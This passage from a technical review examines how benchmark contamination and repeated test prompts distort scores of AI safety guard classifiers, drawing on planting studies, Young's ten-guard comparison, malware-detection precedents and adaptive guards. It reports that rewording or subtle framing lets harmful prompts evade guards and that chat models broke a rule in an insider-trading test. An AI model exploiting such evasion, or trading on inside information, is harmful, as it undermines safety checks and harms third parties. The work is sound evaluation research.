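3. A second model starts from the same point and trains for just as long, but without the planted items.
4. Both models take the test on both halves.

The items planted in the training data are chosen at random, so the two halves are equally difficult on average and contain the same kinds of items. A difference between the models on the planted half therefore comes from the planting or from random variation in training. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) uses this design with a small language model and 200 planted and 200 unplanted questions. The contaminated and clean runs have the same number of training steps and the same amount of text.

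In an early example from 2023, Yang and colleagues showed that a model with 13 billion parameters trained on reworded or translated test items can match much larger models, according to *CleanScore* (2026).

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, planted items from MuSR, a benchmark of 250 reasoning problems. They wrote four new versions of each of 125 problems and put these 500 into a training set of 10,000 examples, in place of 500 others. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models led the clean ones by these margins:

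| Base model | Lead on the 125 planted problems | Lead on the other 125 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 | 11.4 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 | 11.4 | 3.9 |

Between two thirds and three quarters of the gain also appeared on problems that had no copy in the training data. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on this type of problem rather than from memorizing particular items. For Olmo, part of the lead on problems without copies arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% late in training. A random split of a safety dataset could give a classifier the same kind of advantage, and removing every duplicate would not eliminate it.

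In a separate experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo on exact copies of half the problems in MuSR, then tested it on both halves and on True Detective, a related benchmark of mystery puzzles. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to about 87% on both halves of MuSR but did not improve on True Detective. Olmo scored close to chance on True Detective, so a real improvement might not have shown up there. The copies also came with worked solutions from a stronger model, which could account for part of the gain on MuSR.

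Results differed on MBPP, a set of programming problems. Exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the planted half and 2.4 on the other, which suggests that the model memorized particular items. Reworded copies raised accuracy by 8.7 and 7.2 points respectively, and improved the score on a related programming benchmark from 55.3% to 67.0%. This last gain looks like a real improvement in programming, so not every gain from reworded test items is misleading.

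*Hubble* (2025) planted test items much earlier, during pretraining, when a model learns from a huge general collection of text. A single copy of an item raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks, but accuracy rarely improved on items that had not been planted. Models trained on rewordings of questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, still failed to answer the original questions. Models forgot items that appeared only in the first quarter of training and memorised more when the items appeared in the last quarter. Developers usually fine-tune a guard model on safety data at the end of its training, so test items planted in that data may affect it more than they affected most of the *Hubble* models.

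These experiments also show the limits of using paraphrases to detect contamination. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) measures the gap between each model's scores on original and paraphrased questions, then subtracts the gap for a clean base model. Models trained on the test set did better on the originals by 0.187 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Models trained on the paraphrases did worse on the originals, by 0.091, so the check would miss them. The difference was close to zero for models trained only on the benchmark's official training data, but that training could still have helped them by raising both scores equally.

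There seems to be no published planting experiment on a fine-tuned guard model. StepGuard's developers instead removed benchmark-like examples from their training data. Tehabsim and colleagues ran an experiment closer to planting on MTK, a detector that compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful. They replaced some of the harmful reference prompts with harmful prompts in the style of one attack type, excluded all test prompts from the reference set, and set a new threshold each time. These replacements could substantially change which attacks MTK caught, and sometimes improved detection of one type while worsening detection of others.

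## Comparisons of published prompts with newly written ones

A planting experiment requires training a classifier twice, which outsiders usually cannot do with someone else's guard. But they can write new prompts and compare the guard's detection rate on them with its rate on published ones. A lower rate on the new prompts may mean that the guard memorised the published ones, or that the new prompts are harder or have more debatable labels.

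### Ten guards on published and new prompts

Richard Young compared published and new prompts in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, published in November 2025. He sent each of 1,445 prompts once to each of ten open guard models. Of these prompts, 1,300 came from public datasets: JailbreakBench (plain harmful requests), two collections of jailbreaks, and a collection of ordinary conversations. The other 145 were new, and most present a harmful request as academic research, a company's security test, or a personal emergency.

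For each guard, Young calculated accuracy, the share of all prompts that received the right verdict. His comparison covers nine of the ten guards:

| Guard | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
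| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

Young concludes that benchmark scores can be misleading. He suggests that the two guards with the smallest gaps may be better choices against new attacks, despite their lower overall accuracy.

### Detection of harmful prompts alone

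The two accuracies are not directly comparable, because 500 of the 1,300 published prompts are acceptable but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A program that passed every prompt would score 38.5% on the published set and 6.9% on the new one, a gap of 31.6 points, without having memorised anything. LlamaGuard-3-8B is close to such a program, as it passed 97.3% of acceptable prompts and caught only 21.8% of harmful ones.

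Young does not report separate detection rates for published and new harmful prompts, but one can calculate them within narrow limits from his tables. The calculation below for Qwen3Guard-8B is not his.

1. The guard caught 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, or 767.
2. It was right on 33.8% of the 145 new prompts, or 49.
3. Between 0 and 10 of those 49 correct verdicts were on acceptable prompts. The guard therefore caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 new harmful prompts, or 28.9% to 36.3%.
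4. The remaining 718 to 728 detections were among the 800 published harmful prompts, which gives 89.8% to 91.0%.

In general, if a guard caught H harmful prompts in total, was right on N new prompts, and passed k of the 10 acceptable new ones,

detection rate, new = (N − k) / 135

detection rate, published = (H − N + k) / 800

Letting k run from 0 to 10 gives these ranges:

| Guard | Published harmful prompts caught | New harmful prompts caught | Drop (points) |
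|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 90% to 91% | 29% to 36% | 53 to 62 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 82% to 83% | 43% to 50% | 31 to 40 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 48% to 49% | 19% to 26% | 22 to 31 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 48% to 49% | 22% to 30% | 18 to 27 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 58% to 59% | 47% to 55% | 3 to 12 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 32% to 34% | 24% to 32% | 0 to 9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 49% to 51% | 46% to 53% | −4 to 5 |
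| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 21% to 22% | 19% to 27% | −6 to 3 |

The table omits WildGuard because its published figures do not add up exactly, but its detection rate also fell by roughly 40 to 50 points. The acceptable prompts in the paper's list of sources add up to 100 more than the paper's stated total. The calculation uses the stated total, which matches the paper's count by category and reproduces the published accuracies of all eight guards in the table.

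The gap for LlamaGuard-3-8B therefore almost disappears, and so does most of the gap for ShieldGemma-9B. There are only 135 new harmful prompts, so the detection rate on them has a 95% margin of error of about 7 to 8 points, and chance could explain any of the last four drops. The drops for Qwen3Guard, WildGuard, Granite-Guardian-3.3, Nemotron and ShieldGemma-2B are too large to be explained by chance.

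A small drop in accuracy from published to new prompts is a poor reason to choose a guard model. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, but it gave the wrong verdict or no readable verdict on 34% of acceptable prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B failed on only 12% of them and caught almost as many of the new harmful prompts. Its accuracy dropped more because it did much better on the published ones.

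### Subtle prompts and debatable labels

The remaining drops could come from the style of the new prompts. Young wanted to test whether guards miss sophisticated attacks, so the new prompts avoid openly harmful wording. Across the guards, the error rate was 96.8% on requests framed as corporate business and 76.6% on requests framed as research.

But the guards' error rates also varied widely between kinds of published prompts. They misclassified 9% to 28% of JailbreakBench's harmful requests, depending on the category, and 55% to 57% of the published jailbreaks. Error rates can therefore differ by 27 points or more between styles of prompt even when none of the prompts are new.

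A rough calculation suggests that the guards handled the blunter new prompts well. Young gives error rates for five subtle categories, which contain 105 of the 145 new prompts. On average, a guard judged about 53 of the 145 correctly, including about 16 of the 105 subtle ones. That leaves about 37 correct verdicts on the other 40 prompts, which consist of 10 acceptable prompts and 30 harmful ones in categories such as direct requests for dangerous help. If the guards passed all the acceptable prompts, they caught about 27 of the 30 harmful ones, or 90%. This figure is uncertain because the two tables used to calculate it are not fully consistent. For example, one gives an error rate of 17.4% on acceptable prompts, while the other implies about 12%. Still, it suggests that the guards struggled mainly because prompts were subtle rather than because they were new.

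Some of the prompts could also be innocent. One boundary case is "What household chemicals should never be mixed together?" Another prompt comes from a customer who missed a refund deadline because of a death in the family. There is no obvious reason for a guard that screens for violence or weapons to flag either, but passing such prompts counted as an error. The annotators of the new prompts agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they could still have applied a stricter policy than the guard's developers did.

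Labeling errors would have to be very common to explain all of Qwen3Guard's drop in detection rate. It caught at most 49 of the 135 new prompts labeled harmful, so its detection rate would reach 90% only if at least 81 of the 135 were acceptable. That seems high, but 75 of the prompts use a research or business framing, and many of those are ambiguous, such as a question about how a company detects "subtle machinery degradation".

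Unreadable outputs probably explain little of the drop. Two of the guards sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it, and outputs without a recognisable verdict counted as errors. But such outputs were no more common in the five subtle categories (between 1% and 10% of responses) than for the published jailbreaks (about 10% to 11%).

The instructions that accompany the prompt can matter more. Young reran five guards with seven instruction templates. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, a spread about as large as its drop in detection. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1 point.

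Young acknowledges that the study's choice of attack styles may have biased the results, and that the results do not prove contamination. The gap could also come from a difference in the kind of prompt or from guards that learned the style of public benchmarks. Results from source-level hold-out are ambiguous in much the same way.

New prompts can also be easier than published ones. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 50 prompts to test their small guard. One version of the guard had an F1 of 0.87 on these prompts and 0.67 on 200 JailbreakBench prompts. If half of the JailbreakBench prompts are harmful, a program that flagged everything would also score 0.67 on them. The team used the 50 new prompts to guide design decisions, which may have raised the guard's score on those prompts. They also acknowledge that the language model may have reproduced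 well-known attacks.

### A published prompt that made models do worse

Researchers at the Aithos Foundation found the opposite pattern in chat models. In *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, they used a well-known test prompt from November 2023 in which an assistant has a chance to take part in illegal insider trading. They wrote 200 versions with the same meaning, of which 50 were much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. They sent every version to each model 100 times and measured how often the model broke the rule.

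The newer Llama and Qwen models did worst on the exact published prompt. Llama 3.3 broke the rule in over 85% of runs on the original, but almost never on much shorter versions. Qwen 3 broke it in about 31% of runs on the original and rarely on much shorter or much longer versions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time, whatever the wording.

The Aithos researchers suggest that exposure to the prompt during training may have made models more likely to break the rule on that prompt and close variants, but their results do not establish this. Qwen 3 did about as badly on new versions of similar length as on the published prompt, so the prompt's length or structure may matter more than its exact words. Claude Haiku 3 also broke the rule most often on the original and on versions of similar length, even though its stated training cutoff came before the prompt was public. The researchers' explanation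 for Haiku is that the prompt's length and framing happen to elicit the behaviour well, which could also be true for the newer models. The prompt became well known because it led GPT-4 to trade on inside information, and researchers are more likely to publish a prompt that produces a striking failure.

All 200 versions describe one scenario, so the study is weak evidence about other published prompts. It also tested whether chat models refuse, which is a different task from labelling a prompt as harmful. But it shows that a model can look less safe on a published prompt than on new versions of it, so a comparison of old and new prompts can be wrong in either direction.

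### What rewording can show

Rewording each published prompt without changing the request removes some of the differences in Young's comparison. If a guard has memorised the original wording, its detection rate should fall on the reworded prompts. But guards can also be sensitive to wording they have never seen.

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) measured how often rewording a text changed the verdicts of six safety classifiers, including versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. A language model reworded each text several times, then removed rewordings that it judged to have changed the meaning. At least one rewording changed the verdict to safe for 36% to 75% of the texts that a classifier had confidently rated unsafe, depending on the classifier. The verdict changed for fewer than 1% of the texts that a classifier had confidently rated safe.

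The unsafe groups were probably small. The figures also include any text for which at least one rewording changed the verdict, so a single rewording would have less effect. The asymmetry still matters for detection rates. If a tester rewords only harmful items that a guard already catches, the measured rate can only stay the same or fall. A fair test also has to reword the items the guard missed, because the guard may catch some of them once they are reworded.

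*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that language models often answered a reworded question correctly after failing on the original, and vice versa. The paper warns that sensitivity to wording can therefore look like contamination.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested a safety classifier on conversations made from a small set of handwritten templates. To see whether the classifier relied on the templates, the researchers had a language model paraphrase the conversations. The classifier's AUC fell from 0.993 to 0.829 on the paraphrased conversations, while the AUC of a variant without one of the training components rose from 0.881 to 0.931. The researchers treat a large fall as a sign of template memorisation, but the variant's rise shows that paraphrasing did not make the test harder for every classifier.

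### The ImageNet replication

Image recognition has a more careful precedent for comparing old and new test items. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two widely used collections of labelled images, to find out whether years of testing on the same pictures had inflated image classifiers' scores.

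The new ImageNet test set used photographs from Flickr, the original source, from a similar period. Annotators received nearly the same task and instructions that the original team had used. The final 10,000 images were selected so that annotators agreed with the labels about as often as they had for the original images.

Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues divide such a drop into three parts:

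drop = effect of adapting to the old test set + difference between the two sets + chance

With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about 1 point at most. To distinguish the other two parts, they compared classifiers from about a decade of research. If developers had gradually adapted their classifiers to the old test set, the newer ones should have lost the most on the new images. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and better classifiers lost slightly less. On ImageNet, the relationship was approximately

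new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Classifiers that scored one point higher on the old images scored about 1.1 points higher on the new ones. One of the best classifiers fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, while AlexNet, a much older one, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Because more accurate classifiers tended to lose less, Recht and colleagues doubted that reuse of the test set caused the drop. They could not rule out a form of adaptation that lowers every classifier's accuracy by about the same amount.

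"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" found a better explanation for the drop in accuracy by changing how it selected the new images. It built two more sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, the second from images that at least 70% of annotators had matched to the label and the third from the images with the highest agreement. Compared with the original test, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the main new set and 3.2 points on the second, but rose by 2.1 points on the third. All three sets had correct labels and were equally new, so a small change in selection made a difference of about 14 points.

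Even the main set, which the team had matched to the original, was harder than intended. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced this to the small number of annotators per image, which makes the measured agreement noisy. Many images in the Flickr pool had low true agreement, but some of these had high measured agreement by chance, so selecting images by measured agreement let in too many difficult ones.

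A simple model from Engstrom and colleagues gives the size of the effect. If n annotators judge each image, the selected set behaves like a mixture in which

share that matches the original = n / (n + s)

and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. The constant s depends on how agreement varies within the pool. With s = 4, one of their illustrative cases, 10 annotators give a set that is 71% like the original, and 40 annotators raise this to 91%. When the team measured agreement again with 40 annotators per image, it averaged 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correction, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

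Nobody matched Young's new prompts to the published ones, so they were not a replication in this sense. The ranking of the guards also changed much more than the ranking of the image classifiers. Qwen3Guard caught more of the published harmful prompts than Granite-Guardian-3.3, but fewer of the new ones. A general increase in difficulty does not easily explain that reversal, so the reversal is better evidence of overfitting than the drop itself. However, the output parser may also explain the reversal. Young's description of it mentions "safe" and "unsafe" labels but not "controversial", Qwen3Guard's third label. If the parser did not count "controversial" as a detection, subtle prompts would have lowered Qwen3Guard's score the most.

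### Matching old and new items

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, show how to match a new test more closely. They commissioned 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, with similar numbers of steps and similarly large answers. Then they checked the match in three ways:

- They showed people four old problems and one new one. People picked out the new problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
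- People with 15 minutes solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new problems were no harder.
- Two language models whose training data predates GSM8K scored about the same on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little or no drop. These checks make it unlikely that a difference in difficulty explains the larger drops.

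A test of safety classifiers could use the same approach with pairs of prompts:

1. The tester draws published items at random, with fixed numbers of harmful and acceptable ones.
2. For each item, a writer who has not seen the guard's verdicts creates a new one. It has the same kind of intent, framing and length, but asks for something different, so that it is not a near-duplicate. A plain request for help with one kind of fraud might become a plain request about another.
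3. Annotators label both items under one written policy, without knowing which is new. The tester drops pairs whose labels differ.
4. Other people rate how obvious the harm is. The tester uses one group's ratings to select the pairs and a separate group's ratings to check the match, which guards against the error in the ImageNet replication.
5. The guard judges every item at the same threshold with all caches off, and the new items stay private until the test is over.

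Suppose there are n harmful pairs. The guard catches only the old item in b of them and only the new item in c. The drop in its detection rate and the standard error are

drop = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

With 300 pairs, b = 45, and c = 15, the drop is 10 points with a 95% margin of error of 4.9 points. If the guard caught 80% of 300 old items and 70% of 300 unpaired new ones, the margin would be 6.9 points. The same formulas apply to false positives on the acceptable pairs.

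The old and new prompts are never perfectly matched, so the tester should also run reference classifiers whose training ended before the old prompts were public. Suppose the classifier under test scores 10 points lower on the new prompts than on the old ones, and the reference classifiers score 4 points lower on the same pairs. The new prompts are then probably slightly harder, which leaves about 6 of the 10 points unexplained by difficulty.

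Simple subtraction assumes that extra difficulty costs every guard the same number of points. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, avoid this assumption by fitting a curve to the scores of many reference models on both tests. The curve predicts a model's score on the old test from its score on the new one:

contamination effect = actual old score − predicted old score

In one illustration, a model scores 72% on the old test and 60% on the new one, a drop of 12 points. But the old test is harder, and reference models that score 60% on the new test would be expected to score only 37% on the old one. The estimated effect is therefore the difference between 72% and 37%, or 35 points, rather than 12.

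Suitable reference models may be hard to find for guards, because many developers train on the same public datasets. If the reference guards have memorised the old items too, the correction removes part of the effect the tester wants to measure. Dekoninck and colleagues note that contaminated reference models make their test less likely to detect contamination.

Adding a reworded version of each published prompt would help show what the classifier has memorised. If it catches the published prompts but misses many of the reworded ones, and the reference classifiers don't miss as many, it probably depends on the original wording. If it catches the reworded prompts but misses the matched new ones, it has probably learned to recognise those particular requests but not others of the same kind.

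## How deployed systems come to recognise repeated inputs

Newly written prompts are new only the first time a tester uses them. Many deployed systems change in response to tests and attacks. Moderators add an image to a list, an antivirus company sends out an update, or a developer retrains a guard on last week's attacks. If the tester then runs the same items again, the detection rate partly measures whether the system recognises them, even with caches switched off.

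### Lists of known images

Platforms that look for images of child sexual abuse often compare each upload with a list of known images. The list contains a hash of each image instead of the image itself. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology*, a report by the UK's communications regulator, explains that cryptographic hashes identify exact copies of a file, while perceptual hashes can also identify very similar images. A simple perceptual hash works like this:

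1. The program shrinks the image to a small grid of grey squares.
2. It writes a 1 for each square that is brighter than average and a 0 for each of the others.
3. It compares this code with every code on the list and counts the positions that differ.
4. If the count is below a threshold, it reports a match.

Resizing or compressing an image changes few of the digits, so the altered copy still matches.

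PhotoDNA, which Microsoft helped to develop, is a widely used perceptual hash. According to *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children claims that PhotoDNA misses fewer than 2% of known images and wrongly matches fewer than one image in a trillion. The paper cautions that the second figure is so low that it may rest partly on mathematical assumptions. Neither figure covers new images, which PhotoDNA cannot detect until someone identifies them and adds them to the database.

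Platforms use image classifiers to find new material. Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* recommends them for images that hashing misses, usually because nobody has catalogued them yet. *Separating fact from fiction*, from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which works to remove such images from the internet, also lists the detection of known and of unknown imagery as different tools.

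A combined detection rate for known and new images depends mostly on how many of each the tester included. Suppose a hash list catches 98% of known images and no new ones. It scores 88.2% on a test with 900 known and 100 new images, but 49% on a test with 500 of each. If moderators then add all the new images to the list, a second run of either test gives about 98%, but the system still can't detect images that aren't on the list.

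A text guardrail with a list of blocked prompts has the same weakness. Its operator can raise the score on a fixed test to 100% by adding every missed prompt to the list.

### Antivirus tests with later malware

Antivirus companies have dealt with this problem for much longer than developers of guard models. Their products compare files with signatures, which are patterns from known malware, and the companies send out new signatures daily or hourly. The products also use heuristics, general rules that can catch malware nobody has catalogued. In an ordinary test, a product can use everything its maker has learned so far. In a retrospective test, the tester stops updating the product on a certain date and then tests it only on malware that appeared later.

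An Austrian non-profit that tests security software ran both kinds of test on the same 20 products, all frozen on 10 February 2010. AV-Comparatives' *On-demand Detection of Malicious Software* (2010) used about 1.2 million malware samples collected by 3 February. AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test May 2010* (2010) used 27,271 samples that appeared between 11 and 18 February. The products caught 81.8% to 99.6% of the older samples but only 11% to 63% of the new ones. The table shows seven of them, with the rate without an internet connection where AV-Comparatives published one:

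| Product | Older malware | Older malware, offline | New malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| G DATA | 99.6% | | 61% |
| Panda | 99.2% | 73.3% | 63% |
| McAfee | 98.9% | 94.9% | 38% |
| PC Tools | 98.7% | | 17% |
| Symantec | 98.6% | | 43% |
| Microsoft | 96.3% | | 59% |
| Trend Micro | 90.7% | 68.5% | 26% |

PC Tools was 0.9 points behind G DATA on the older malware and 44 points behind on the new malware. An ordinary test therefore barely indicated which product would do better against new threats.

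The offline column matters because some products consulted their makers' online databases (the cloud) in the ordinary test, but none could do so in the retrospective test. Losing that connection accounts for about 26 of the 36 points Panda lost, but only 4 of the 61 McAfee lost. The retrospective test also only scanned files, so it did not count malware that a product would have stopped once it started running. AV-Comparatives tells users not to worry about low percentages if they keep their software up to date.

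By 2015, the retrospective test gave products credit for stopping malware when it ran. For AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016), the testers stopped updating 12 products on 3 March 2015, scanned new malware with them, and ran any samples that the scans missed. The products stopped 47% to 99% of the 1,463 samples. Bitdefender stopped 99% and Fortinet 51%. In the ordinary test from the same month, AV-Comparatives' *File Detection Test March 2015* (2015), they scored 99.7% and 99.6%.

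If a retrospective test let products use the cloud, companies would probably add most of the samples to their online lists before the test ended, because the whole procedure takes so long. The test would then measure how well the products recognise known files rather than how well they handle malware on the day it appears. Some critics still object that products should have cloud access because most users do, which AV-Comparatives calls "a marketing excuse". The critics are right that an offline test underestimates the protection of connected users.

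AV-Comparatives' *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* lists ten retrospective tests from 2009 to 2015 and none since. For its *Malware Protection Test March 2026* (2026), AV-Comparatives stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February and tested the products a month later with the latest updates. All 20 products protected against at least 99% of the malware. The companies had about a month to learn about even the newest samples, so these scores combine recognition with the ability to stop unfamiliar malware. Offline detection rates ranged from 56.1% to 98.6%. These show how much each product depends on the cloud, but not how well it detects new malware, because the products also had the latest updates when tested offline.

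The 2026 test addresses two other forms of repetition. The testers clustered variants of the same malware so that no family would dominate the set. They also removed samples that every product caught, starting with the oldest, though this only reduced the set from 10,030 to 10,000 and hardly affected the scores.

### Training before testing

Researchers can simulate a retrospective test with old data if they know when each item appeared. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) did this with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They first tested two well-known detectors by cross-validation, which mixes all three years in both training and testing. They then trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016. In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with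 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, again training only on apps from 2014.

| Study | Detector | F1, years mixed | F1, training before testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendlebury and colleagues | Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Pendlebury and colleagues | MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Kan and colleagues | Drebin | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Kan and colleagues | DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Pendlebury and colleagues attribute much of the inflation to malware families, groups of closely related programs. A random split usually puts at least one member of every family in the training data, and a detector that knows one member can often recognise the others. In deployment, new families appear after training ends. Jailbreak prompts that share a template may be related in the same way. Part of the drop in F1 could instead come from a difference in training data, because cross-validation trained the detectors on data from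 the whole period and the realistic test trained them only on data from the first year.

Kan and colleagues give three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training item must be older than every test item.
2. Within each period of the test, the malware and the harmless apps must come from the same dates.
3. The share of malware in the test must be close to its share in actual use.

Without the second rule, a detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones instead of malware from harmless apps, much as Fomin's probes could learn to recognise the source of a prompt. The third rule matters for scores such as F1. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained MaMaDroid on a set that was 90% malware, its F1 on later apps was 0.30 when 10% of them were malware and 0.96 when 90% were. A program that flagged everything would have scored about 0.95 on the second set. At a fixed threshold, the detection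 rate doesn't depend on how many acceptable items are in the test.

Later studies also find that detectors get worse over time. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear decline as the gap between training and test data grows. In *Moirae* (2026), a detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 was 92.46% accurate on apps from 2017 but 61.50% on apps from 2021.

Moirae's own system did not train on the older apps. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% from 2017 to 2021, but its detection rate fell to about 77% in 2021. The stable accuracy may also reflect knowledge of the test period. If the system relies on general models that finished training after 2021, their training data may have included text about the malware in the test.

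### Guards that learn from recent attacks

Frequent retraining can slow this decline, but a guard's score then depends on whether it has learned from the attacks in the test. Peng, Michael and colleagues measured this in *Rapid Response* (2024) with six jailbreak strategies. They gave the defence one successful example of each strategy and had a language model write many similar attacks. They then retrained Llama Guard 2, which screened prompts for three chat models, on these attacks and ordinary prompts.

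The retrained guard cut the success rate of new attacks that used the same six strategies by 99.6% on average. It cut the rate by 93.6% for variants it had not trained on, such as requests in Morse code instead of a Caesar cipher. The remaining share of the original success rate was therefore 16 times as large for the variants (6.4%) as for the familiar strategies (0.4%). These are success rates against the whole system, so they also depend on whether the chat model refuses prompts that the guard lets through.

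The gap was larger for a filter that matched text patterns. It cut the success rate more than fifteenfold on the familiar strategies but did considerably worse on the variants, as expected, because it depends on specific wording.

Even the variants closely resembled attacks the guard had learned. The benchmark doesn't test any entirely new strategy, so the 93.6% doesn't show protection against new attacks in general. Peng and colleagues drew the requests inside the attacks from AdvBench, using different ones for training and testing, but AdvBench has so many near-duplicates that some test requests were probably rewordings of training requests.

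More recent guards can learn while in use. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) looks for prompts unlike those it was trained on and updates itself on the attacks it finds. The paper measures the guard's detection rate on jailbreaks as the updates accumulate. Attacks written in Zulu or in Base64, a text encoding, needed more adaptation than others. A score for such a guard is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many examples it had learned from.

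*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) presents a guard that learns from failures in production traffic, with a small amount of human confirmation. The paper argues that methods which store past attacks can stop an attack only after encountering it, and that they generalise weakly to variants. It also argues that AdaptiveGuard can miss harmful prompts that look like ordinary traffic, because these may never trigger an update. The paper promotes a rival method, but its first criticism follows from how such a store works.

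Test prompts can become training data for a guard of this kind. Suppose a tester randomly splits 1,000 new attacks into two halves and sends the first half to a live guard on Monday. The guard catches 300 of the 500, and the operator retrains it on the 200 it missed. On Friday, it catches 480 of the same 500 attacks but only 330 of the 500 in the second half, which it has not received before. Judged by the repeated attacks, the detection rate rose from 60% to 96%, but on new attacks it rose only to about 66%.

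### Test prompts in a provider's logs

Testers can also give their prompts to a developer without meaning to. When a classifier runs on the developer's servers, the tester has to send it every test item. The developer may then keep these prompts and train the next version on them.

*Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) reviews published evaluations of proprietary language models for leaks of test data. It points out that a model that starts out free of contamination can become contaminated because researchers run benchmarks on it. It also found papers that leaked data when they could have avoided it. A leak shows that a provider received the test items, but it doesn't show that the provider trained on them or that any score rose as a result.

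A leaked prompt is most useful to a safety classifier's developer if it comes with a label. A tester can reveal the label by including it in the request or by sending all the harmful items in one batch and all the acceptable ones in another. The provider's staff or another model can also label the prompts later. Even without labels, the provider might notice from repeated prompts that a certain test is popular.

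Whether a provider may store or train on prompts depends on its current terms, which can differ between a free chat product and a paid interface for developers. A provider can also keep prompts for a limited time to detect abuse without training on them. The tester therefore needs to record which service they used and which terms applied on the day of the test. If the classifier runs on the tester's own computer, the prompts stay there unless the software sends them elsewhere.

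This kind of leakage usually takes time to affect a score. If a provider trains a new version every few months, two runs on the same afternoon use the same classifier, so a higher score on the second run must have another cause.

### Detectors that compare successive queries

A deployed system may recognise repeated inputs because it uses a stateful defence, a detector that analyses all the requests from an account together. Researchers developed stateful defences mainly to protect image classifiers. An attacker who can't see inside a classifier may change an image slightly, send it, check the verdict, and repeat this many times until the classifier makes a mistake. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposes a defence that tries to recognise this sequence before the attack succeeds and then cancels the account. This defence can't detect attackers who prepare everything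 offline and never send a series of queries.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual design. The defence turns each new input x into a set of features H(x) and compares them with the features of every stored query q. It steps in if

similarity(H(x), H(q)) > τ for any stored q

where τ is a threshold. It may then reject the query or ban the account. One such defence, Blacklight, reduced the success of some leading attacks to as little as 0%, though *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that other known attacks get past it.

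The same paper warns that these defences may flag a series of similar harmless inputs, such as stills from a security camera. A safety test with several wordings of each request looks much the same. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones, and a stateful defence rejects every rewording of an earlier request. The tester sends 100 harmful and 100 acceptable requests in five wordings each:

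| | First wordings flagged | Later wordings rejected | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 of 100 | 400 of 400 | 96% |
| Acceptable | 5 of 100 | 400 of 400 | 81% |

A user who sends one request would face the original rates of 80% and 5%. If the tester sent only harmful prompts, the 96% would look like an excellent result, and the test would not reveal the false alarms. If the service banned the account halfway through, it would reject every later prompt, and software that counts rejections as detections would report a 100% detection rate for the second half.

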